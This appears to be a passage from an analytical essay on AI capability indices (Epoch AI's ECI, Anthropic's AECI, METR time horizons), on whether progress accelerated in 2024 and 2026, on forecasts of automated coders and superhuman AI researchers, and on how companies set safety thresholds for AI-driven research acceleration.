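where C is capability on the raw scale, before Epoch AI stretches it into ECI points. The formula gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 (C = 1.60) and three hours for GPT-5 (C = 2.65). METR's own estimates from January 2026 are 3.5 minutes and 3.6 hours.

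The conversion has an R² of 0.85, so capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A similar calculation from GPQA Diamond scores alone gives 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data is 0.62. The combined index is therefore a better guide to task length than a typical single test. But mixing old and new models in the sample raises all of these figures.

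On this conversion, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A steady gain at that rate multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, every year, so the horizon doubles about every four months. The ends of the interval give yearly multiples of 5.3 and 12.

At that pace, the horizon would grow from GPT-5's three hours to 23 hours after one year and about 175 hours after two. The index would rise by the same amount in both years, while the horizon would gain 20 hours in the first and about 150 in the second.

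### The missing natural unit

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that neither picture is the true one. Nobody has found a unit of AI capability that, like a degree Celsius, is the same size step everywhere on its scale. The spacing between models on the ECI depends on the assumed curve and on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. If the shapes could differ, the scores would determine only the models' order.

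Measuring capability in hours leads to odd conclusions. After METR's correction, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to hours, that one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The essay suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so the logarithm of the horizon may be closer to what we mean by ability. On that scale, the exponential growth in horizons becomes a roughly straight line, much like the ECI's.

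This is a strong objection to the claim that AI progress simply "is" linear or exponential, but a weaker one to the claim that progress changed pace at a particular time. Suppose the speed of progress on some scale doubles on a certain day. Any smooth change of scale multiplies the speed just before and just after that day by the same factor, so the speed still doubles. For example, if capability growth rises from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year when a model has a one-hour horizon, growth in the horizon at that moment rises from 1.3 to 2.5 hours a year. A change of scale can create or hide a sharp break only if it has a break of its own at the same point.

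That reply has limits. With so few models, it is hard to tell a sharp break from a gradual bend, which a change of scale can straighten. The ECI's scale may also have changed in 2024, when many new benchmarks appeared.

### Tests for a break

The Rosetta Stone paper tests for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines to the record-setting models, with the break between them placed where the fit is best. That break falls in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. By the paper's conversion, the doubling time of the time horizon fell from 6.4 months to 3.3. METR's data had suggested a similar change, from about seven months to four.

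The later slope is 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the factor of two the researchers required to call it an acceleration. Even a result above the threshold would have been modest evidence. When they tested the method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the observation period. If someone initially thinks an acceleration is as likely as not, and the method always detects a real one, a 38% false-positive rate means a positive result should raise their confidence only to 72%. The researchers recommend using the method as an early warning to check against other evidence.

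In April 2026, Epoch AI tested how well eight curves predicted each of four measures. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to only the early data, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This method penalises curves that fit past scores closely but predict later ones badly.

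Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. Fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions on these three. Reasoning models started higher, and their line was roughly two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

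Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well on at least one measure, so the test is stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it followed any particular curve. The two-line version also benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 could not have known that reasoning models were coming.

### The ECI since 2023

Epoch AI later repeated the two-line fit for the ECI with data from 1 September 2026. The record rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 among the others. The table lists selected models that set the record for their type, and its last column gives the fitted line's value on each model's release date.

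| Model | Released | Reasoning model | ECI | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 | 123.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 130 | 131.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 | 135.6 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Yes | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150 | 150.1 |
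| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Yes | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Yes | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Yes | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes | 162.5 | 162.0 |

Among reasoning models, the record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. The pace on this index seems to have picked up once, in 2024, and held steady afterwards. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored about 161 and 162, so neither set a record.

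The data end before the release of GPT-6 Astra. If we extend the trend line to early September, it reaches about 165, and Epoch AI's method gives a 90% chance that a new record at that date would fall between 162 and 171. A single model scoring within that wide range would be little evidence that the pace had changed again.

The size of the 2024 change is less certain than its direction. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which included models from before 2023, found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and growth in METR's horizon by 40% in October. By comparison, going from 6 points a year to 14 is an increase of about 130%. Starting the series at GPT-4 probably makes the older trend look slower, because GPT-4 was well above the trend line when it came out.

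It is also unclear how much of the change was due to reasoning models. Among models without reasoning, the record score rose about 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then about 11 points a year up to GPT-4.5. These endpoints exaggerate the contrast, and GPT-4's 90% interval runs from about 121 to 130. Still, the figures suggest that progress among models without reasoning sped up too. Epoch AI cautions that several things changed within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning. Changes in the tests are another possible explanation.

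### Whether two indices share one artefact

The essay on the missing y-axis explains how the 2024 acceleration could have occurred without models improving any faster. Many benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. If such tests gained weight in the ECI, the index would rise faster even if the rate of progress in every subject stayed the same.

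Suppose models gain 10 points a year in mathematics and programming and 4 in everything else. An index that weights the two groups equally rises by 7 points a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight of mathematics and programming to 80%, the index rises by 8.8 points a year.

METR's suite may have a similar flaw. About a quarter of its tasks are very short, single-step software actions, and most of the rest are longer and have many steps. Gains on each step compound over a longer task, so success rates can rise faster once models reach those tasks. According to the essay, METR's overall success rate began rising faster at about 25%, roughly where the short tasks run out. If the suite does have this flaw, the ECI and the time horizon don't corroborate each other, because both moved to multi-step tests at about the time reasoning models arrived.

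The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. In the ECI fit, benchmarks from 2024 or later have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. But steeper slopes alone don't make the index wrong, because the fit estimates and accounts for each benchmark's slope. The essay acknowledges this, and adds that the slopes of older benchmarks might look shallow only because most of the models tested on them scored near the maximum.

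WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, which is consistent with both accounts. The essay would predict this because WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark, so its mix of subjects did not shift in 2024. Epoch AI's explanation is that the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not emphasised in reinforcement learning. The benchmark also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest break in the trend.

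Epoch AI's three accelerating measures all lean towards mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. So even if the acceleration is real, it may not extend to work that is harder to check. A better test would give models from 2023 onwards questions of the same type, ranging from easy to very hard, in fields outside mathematics and programming.

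The essay considers economic measures the least bad alternative, because a dollar means the same thing whichever tests are popular. But growth in a dollar total can also speed up because the mix of what it counts changes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Over the longer run, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Even if both companies had kept to those rates, the total would have grown faster each year as Anthropic's share increased.

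### Anthropic's index and its slope ratio

Anthropic maintains its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), to watch for changes in how fast its own models improve. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the AECI applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores.

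Anthropic takes the models that set a new company record and picks a breakpoint. It fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divides the later slope by the earlier slope. A ratio of 1 would mean steady progress. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried each of the three preceding models as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

The range is wide because the same jump looks steeper over a shorter period. Suppose the old trend is 15 points a year and a new model scores 6 points above it. If the later line starts two months before the model's release, its slope is 15 + 6/(2/12), or 51 points a year, which is 3.4 times the old slope. If it starts four and a half months before, the slope is 31 points a year, or 2.1 times the old one. The announcement date matters for the same reason. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24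 February, six weeks before the company announced it.

Anthropic also tested the ratio by removing groups of benchmarks and models. The upward bend remained, but its size varied a good deal. Most of the benchmarks are too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and the company considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty.

Anthropic tracks the ratio because its safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold, mainly because staff who used the model daily did not find it close to replacing researchers. After interviewing the people involved, the company attributes the gains it could identify behind the bend to human research, done without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic gave external reviewers more information but regards the details as too sensitive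 to publish, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the help that earlier models gave, so we can't use it to predict how much Mythos Preview will help develop its successors. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as working without AI. But research also needs computing power, and Anthropic estimates that this gain speeds up overall progress less than twofold. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. Todd doubts the fourfold figure and estimates that overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast.

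Todd thinks the most likely explanations for the jump are chance and an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. A company can't keep making increases of that size, so if the large training run caused the jump, it brought forward progress that would have come later.

The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was close to the earlier trend rather than the steeper line. It came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 compares both models with the trend through Opus 4.6, which rises by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 points above that trend, within the usual scatter, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 above. Zvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* also places Opus 4.7 almost exactly on the old trend.

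This is only weak evidence that the jump was a one-off. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, so Mythos Preview could have sped up work on it only through internal use before the announcement. And because Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, it set no record and isn't included in the slope ratio. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 did not surpass Mythos Preview either. The first later model that could have extended the record was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described in June as the most capable it had trained. Anthropic still tracked the AECI in its card for Claude Opus 5.

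### How the two indices can disagree about one model

Mythos Preview was far above trend on Anthropic's index, but outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch AI's. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics. Suppose a model gains 6 points in agentic programming and 2 in mathematics over two months, when the usual gain is 2.3. An index weighted 70% to programming and 30% to mathematics rises by 4.8 points, about twice the usual pace, while one with those weights reversed rises by 3.2, or about 1.4 times.

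Benchmarks can't be the main reason the two verdicts differ here. Epoch AI's September data include no score for Mythos Preview. As a reader of Todd's article pointed out, the outside estimate of about 161 came from converting Anthropic's own AECI scores, so both verdicts depend on the same test results. Todd has also heard that 161 is slightly too high.

The comparison group probably matters more. Anthropic's trend line includes only its own models, while Epoch AI's includes the best from any developer. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECI of 155.0 in February 2026, about two points below Epoch AI's line. A score of 161 for Mythos Preview in April would be a gain of six points in two months, which would take about five months at 14 points a year. But GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 158.6 in March, and Epoch AI's line was at about 159.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the same score would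 be only about 1.5 points above the industry's trend.

The conversion was also difficult because of a mistake in Anthropic's scale. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and one in October 2024. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the Mythos Preview card gave the October release a score of 130, whereas Epoch AI gives that score to the June release. Anthropic corrected this in the Opus 4.7 card. The mistake made AECI scores too high for comparison with the ECI, but it did not affect the slope ratio, because shifting or stretching the whole scale changes both slopes by the same factor.

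Progress can also be checked against task length, which depends on neither index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fitted the logarithm of METR's horizons to AECI scores, with an R² above 0.99 for the 50% horizon, though this sample too mixes old and new models. For Mythos Preview, the fit predicted a 50% horizon of 40 hours, too long for METR's suite to measure, and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours. METR later measured the 80% horizon at about four hours. This is well above the 2.6 hours predicted for Opus 4.7, so the jump also appears on METR's tasks, but it is smaller than the AECI implied.

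Epoch AI's scores for later Anthropic models give little sign that the jump began a faster trend. Opus 4.7 scored 155.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 157.7, both about four points below the industry line on their release dates. Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, scored 162.5 in June, half a point above the line. If Mythos Preview was at about 161, Anthropic's best score rose only 1.5 points in the next two months, less than the 2.4 expected at the usual pace. Fable 5 has safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, which may have lowered its score slightly.

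## What forecasts follow from one growing quantity and from many separate ones

A forecaster who accepts a single scale of capability can plot the record scores, extend the line and convert the result into something observable, such as the length of task a model could complete. A forecaster who thinks abilities are separate needs a trend for each one and must decide which ones a job requires. People have tried both methods to forecast when AI will be able to do the work of AI researchers.

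### Extending the frontier line

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the simplest forecast from one growing quantity. The record score on its capability scale rose by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the record would rise from GPT-5's 2.65 to about 4.3 by October 2028, three years after the forecast. The paper gives a score of around 4.4 and converts it to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

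The 17-week figure doesn't match the paper's own formula. With C at 4.4, e^(3.69C − 4.58) gives about 115,000 minutes, or 1,920 hours. That is 11 weeks at 24 hours a day, or 48 weeks at 40 hours a week. METR counts the hours people spend working, so the forecast is for tasks that take a person most of a year.

Small changes to the line change the horizon a lot. Using 4.3 instead of 4.4 shortens it from 48 working weeks to 33. The paper's 95% interval for the pace gives horizons from 11 working weeks to about two and a half working years. The researchers fitted the formula to models with horizons of a few hours at most, so it may not hold for tasks hundreds of times longer.

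So far the index has stayed close to the trend line. A pace of 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points, which would take the record from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to 161 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. The time-horizon forecast is harder to check, because the formula gives a model with that score a horizon of about 21 hours, and METR's suite is unreliable above 16 hours.

The researchers also tested the method on past data. A line fitted to the models available at the start of September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Every model that set a record after that date was a reasoning model, and the data used to fit the line included none. The researchers call this start date maximally pessimistic because they chose it to fall just before the shift to reasoning models.

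A small error in forecasting the index can mean a large error in the predicted time horizon. If a forecaster had expected the index to rise at the paper's earlier pace of 0.35 units a year, but it rose at the later pace of 0.69, the forecast would have been 0.34 units too low after a year. By the paper's formula, the actual time horizon would then be about 3.5 times as long as predicted.

### How much of the trend depends on compute

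An extrapolation like this takes no account of what drives the trend. To separate two of the causes, the Rosetta Stone researchers assumed that

C = k log F + b

Here F is the compute used in training, k is the capability gained from more compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. The logarithm is natural.

The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share a training recipe, so the differences between them should come mostly from compute. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. They then subtracted the contribution of compute, k log F, from the capability of each leading model to get its b, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with about one-sixth of the compute, a reduction by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168).

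The sixfold saving is very uncertain. The largest k of any family, 0.20, implies a fourfold saving, and the smallest, 0.12, implies a twentyfold saving. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no saving to a fiftyfold saving. The researchers were suspicious of the twentyfold result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The value of k may also differ at larger scales. Three families from one developer are also little evidence that it applies to models that now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning.

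On the central estimate, the forecast still depends heavily on spending continuing to grow. Better algorithms contribute 0.3 of the 0.55 units a year, and training compute, which grows roughly 4.5-fold a year, contributes about 0.25. If developers stopped increasing training compute and algorithms improved as before, the time horizon would double about every eight months instead of every four. By October 2028 it would reach about two working weeks instead of most of a year. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, since researchers need compute for their experiments.

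### From an index to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, goes further and models what drives progress. Its main quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In the August 2026 version, the index starts at 161 ECI points and initially rises by 15 a year, and every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. In the model, AI takes over more of the coding as the index rises, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster.

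It forecasts the arrival of an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The difficult part is deciding how much effective compute that takes. The group first used METR's time horizons, but it isn't clear which horizon would be long enough, or whether any would.

Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier. Ten doublings would take the horizon from two hours to about 2,000, a working year. At five months each, they would take 50 months. The total falls to 33 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and rises to 80 if each takes 10% more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that this one assumption could move the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

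Todd gives the usual argument for faster doublings. Once AI has learned to plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks of several weeks, it should be able to handle tasks of several months. One of his readers replied that people don't work this way, since a junior programmer who becomes good at multi-week tasks doesn't automatically become as good as a senior one at guiding a project for years.

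Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two methods that depend less on this dispute. The one they favour uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how changing one of the estimates moves the date.

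| Estimates | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The doubling time is the weakest of these inputs. It comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. The forecasters argue that if staff always exaggerate by the same amount, the growth rate would not be distorted much. But the earlier survey reported the median answer of the heaviest Claude Code users, and the later one reported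 a geometric mean, so the two may not be comparable.

A reader of the update raised a more basic objection. No matter how much AI speeds up human programmers, the speedup is not evidence that AI could work without them. If one essential part of the job still needs a person, a company that dismissed all its programmers would get nothing done.

The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and the forecasters extend this trend to the revenue they would expect a company with an automated coder to have. They admit that revenue also depends on how much compute a company uses to serve customers and on its profit margins.

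All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for confidence. It is a fairly weak reason because the full model uses the same path of effective compute whichever method sets the target, so an error in that path would move all three dates together. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have chosen estimates that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

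### When the slowest skill sets the date

A skill-by-skill forecast starts from how far each skill is below the level a job requires and how quickly it is improving. Computer use, for example, was roughly 50 times behind software in 2025, which is a lag of about 23 months at one doubling every four months. The table covers computer use and two invented skills.

| Skill | Shortfall | Doubling time | Time until it is good enough |
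|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 4-fold | 4 months | 8 months |
| Using a computer screen | 50-fold | 4 months | 23 months |
| A slow-moving skill | 32-fold | 20 months | 100 months |

AI could become able to do a job that needs only software skills in eight months, but a job that also needs computer use and a third, slower-improving skill would take over eight years. Doubling the speed of progress in software and computer use would not bring the later date forward, while doubling it in the third skill would bring it forward by more than four years. An average of the three would be misleading because it would keep rising quickly long before AI could do the whole job.

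The two views also lead to different levels of confidence about when AI will be able to do a job. A job might require five skills, with an 80% chance for each that AI will be good enough at it by 2030. If one underlying quantity controls all five, so that AI reaches the required level in all of them at once, the chance that it can do the job by then is 80%. If the skills are independent, the chance is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Real skills are probably somewhere in between, since training on one often helps with some of the others.

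METR says the date and speed of automation will probably depend on the last skills to be automated. Those skills have the least data. Its 2025 comparison had few fields with short time horizons, so METR couldn't tell whether lagging fields tend to catch up or stagnate. The 20-month doubling time in the table is Tesla's rate for self-driving, a separate technology from language models. If one skill were delaying the automation of a valuable job, it would also attract investment, which might speed up progress on that skill.

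In 2025, METR thought that even fields in which AI could replace people for only seconds or minutes might reach horizons of days to weeks within five years. Going from two minutes to a 40-hour week takes about ten doublings, which would take three and a half years if each doubling took four months, but 17 years if each took 20 months.

Forecasts can differ this much even within software, and a single time horizon for software would hide the difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% chance of completing certain software tasks that would take people years or even decades. These tasks need few new ideas, and a program can easily check the results. At 90% reliability, the predicted task length is hours or days.

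### Models built from tasks

METR's February 2026 model combines parts of both approaches. It divides AI research into many tasks and assumes that none can substitute for another, so the tasks people still do limit the speed of research. If AI does a share f of the tasks almost instantly, human researchers can work only on the rest, and their effective labour rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − f). This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much one slow component limits a whole system.

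Research also requires compute, so output rises more slowly than effective labour. In the model, output is proportional to

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is the number of human researchers, C is now the available compute, and α and ζ set how much each contributes. The model's assumptions allow α to range from about 0.1 to 0.35. The table uses α = 0.25 and holds compute fixed.

| Share of tasks automated | Effective labour | Research output |
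|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 3.2 times |

The share of automated tasks follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. Each time effective compute grows by a fixed factor, the share rises one step, from 50% to 73%, then 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%. METR puts that factor between 4.5 and 67. Effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year at the start of 2026. At that rate, one step would take between seven and 20 months, and all five would take between three and eight years. When the model also includes slower growth in compute after 2029 and AI's contribution to research, its median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

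The model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's, and does not use time horizons. Thomas Kwa, who wrote it, describes the parameter values as educated guesses and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. But he found that 99% automation came after 2036 only when he assumed both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to research. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

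This confidence depends on the S-curve. The model places its many tasks on one scale, and rising effective compute eventually automates nearly all of them. Someone who believes in separate abilities could reject that assumption and accept the rest of the model. If a tenth of research tasks depended on a skill that more compute didn't improve, automation would stop at 90%. Effective labour would then never rise more than tenfold, and at fixed compute, research output would stay below twice its starting level.

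### How the forecasts have done

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it made dated, numerical predictions about many separate trends. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable trends were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75% in July. The August update gives a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which trends to count and how to combine them.

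The scenario has AI taking over coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after it was published. At 75% of that pace, this would take 28 months and happen in mid-2027. However, that calculation assumes every trend slowed equally, and some were much slower than others. The factor by which AI speeds up AI software research lagged far behind the rest, partly because the scenario's authors now think it was lower in early 2025 than they had assumed. Their largest error was on public concern about AI, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had.

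AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts later and then earlier. The December 2025 version of its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. Much of the delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was then late 2029. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, partly because the group had added newer models and METR's revised suite.

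In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

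These results are consistent with the steady line on Epoch AI's index, because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. The results are also hard for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

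Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is partly compatible with METR's, because spending on staff, data and experiments could have grown even if training compute did not speed up, but it leaves less of the acceleration to attribute to AI.

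If METR is right, the AI Futures Project's model was too cautious. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

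The forecast from METR's simpler model was probably too slow as well. Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In METR's model, a factor of 12 means AI does 92% of the tasks, a share it would reach only in late 2028 under mid-range assumptions. Self-reports tend to be too high, so the real share is probably lower. But the factor of 12 fits the estimated speed-up, because with α at 0.25, multiplying effective labour by 12 multiplies research output by 1.9.

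All of the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At this milestone, which comes after an automated coder, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The forecasters' simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they restricted the full model to simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, its median moved to February 2027.

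That last date is the least reliable, because it comes from the small share of simulations in which events had already gone in a way that was very unlikely under the model, and the forecasters have not worked out why the model was wrong. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Sceptics of general forecasts have also misjudged progress on single skills. Anson Ho, one of the Rosetta Stone researchers, argued in May 2025 that software time horizons are weak evidence about other work. In the same essay, he expected scores on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld to pass 85% by the end of that year. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 still scored only 83.5% on a revised version of the benchmark.

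### Whether to trust the straight lines

Ho (2025) warns in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that people who measure AI progress on software today may be mistaking gains in one domain for general progress, as they could have done with chess. An analyst who had measured time horizons on chess would have concluded that AI systems of the early 1990s could do tasks lasting hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but some researchers at the time did regard chess as a step towards general intelligence.

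Ho also asks why AI had not already automated email, when most emails take a person less than an hour to write. He answers that a good reply often depends on earlier conversations and the sender's preferences, which the model can't access. A higher score on the general scale would not provide that access. Companies would have to record more of what their staff say and do, which raises privacy and security problems that take additional time to solve.

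Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates the length of the tasks AI can do in real research by a factor of more than 100, and that the gap is widening.

Defenders of extrapolation can accept the factor of 100. It is fewer than seven doublings, so at four months each, AI's performance on real work would reach the level forecast for today a little over two years late. They can still expect AI to be able to do the work, only later. This defence fails if performance on real work also improves more slowly than the forecast assumes. At eight months per doubling, the delay is about four and a half years, and the gap between forecast and actual performance keeps growing in the meantime.

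OpenAI's records are consistent with both views, because the 50% horizon seems to have grown quickly in 2026 and the 80% horizon hardly at all. Which trend matters depends on the work. A researcher who can check results easily may gain a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time, but a company can't let such an agent run payroll unsupervised.

The best argument for extrapolating the trend lines is that they have continued even as the causes of progress changed. Developers moved from larger training runs to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and the index kept rising, if anything faster. METR's February note lists four sources of improvement so far (pretraining, training on human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and more compute at run time) and suggests that one or two more could keep progress going. Critics may answer that each source eventually runs out and nothing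 guarantees a replacement, which is a reason to widen a forecast's range but doesn't show when the trend will slow. Even before METR's report, Todd thought that if the trends merely continued, they would probably bring something like AGI in three to four years.

### What each view implies for safety thresholds

AI companies also use forecasts and trends to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. For AI research, it makes sense to watch a general trend, because faster research would raise every other capability. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for a doubling of the pace, which it tracks partly through its own index.

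Such a threshold is hard to apply precisely. METR's interval for the acceleration, 1.5 to 2.8, extends both below and above a doubling, and not all of the acceleration is due to AI. A trend's slope also changes only after the models that make it steeper exist. In the Rosetta Stone simulations, the method took two to three months to detect a doubling of the pace with moderate noise, and longer with more noise.

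In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. Cotra went further in November, reading METR's main report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

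A general trend gives much less assurance about a particular danger. Suppose five dangerous skills each have a 20% chance of appearing in the next model. If one quantity determines all five, the chance that at least one appears is 20%. If they are independent, it is 67%. When abilities are separate, AI therefore takes longer to become able to do a job that needs every skill, but it acquires its first dangerous skill sooner.

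This is a strong reason to test cybersecurity and biology capabilities directly. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend for cybersecurity alone, so a company that used that trend to schedule its safeguards would have been about seven months late. Success in cybersecurity is also weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which might depend on practical laboratory knowledge that no programming task requires.

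OpenAI rates AI self-improvement separately as well. The Random Archivist reports in the newsletter post *2027* that the company rated its latest Astra model "High" in that category in November.

A general index can still help a company decide when to run expensive tests. If a new model scores five points above its predecessor, repeating every test is clearly worthwhile. The decision is harder when the new model has the same overall score but has had a lot of new training in one field. The old safety results would still roughly apply if capability is one quantity, but if abilities are separate, the company would have to test that field again before release.
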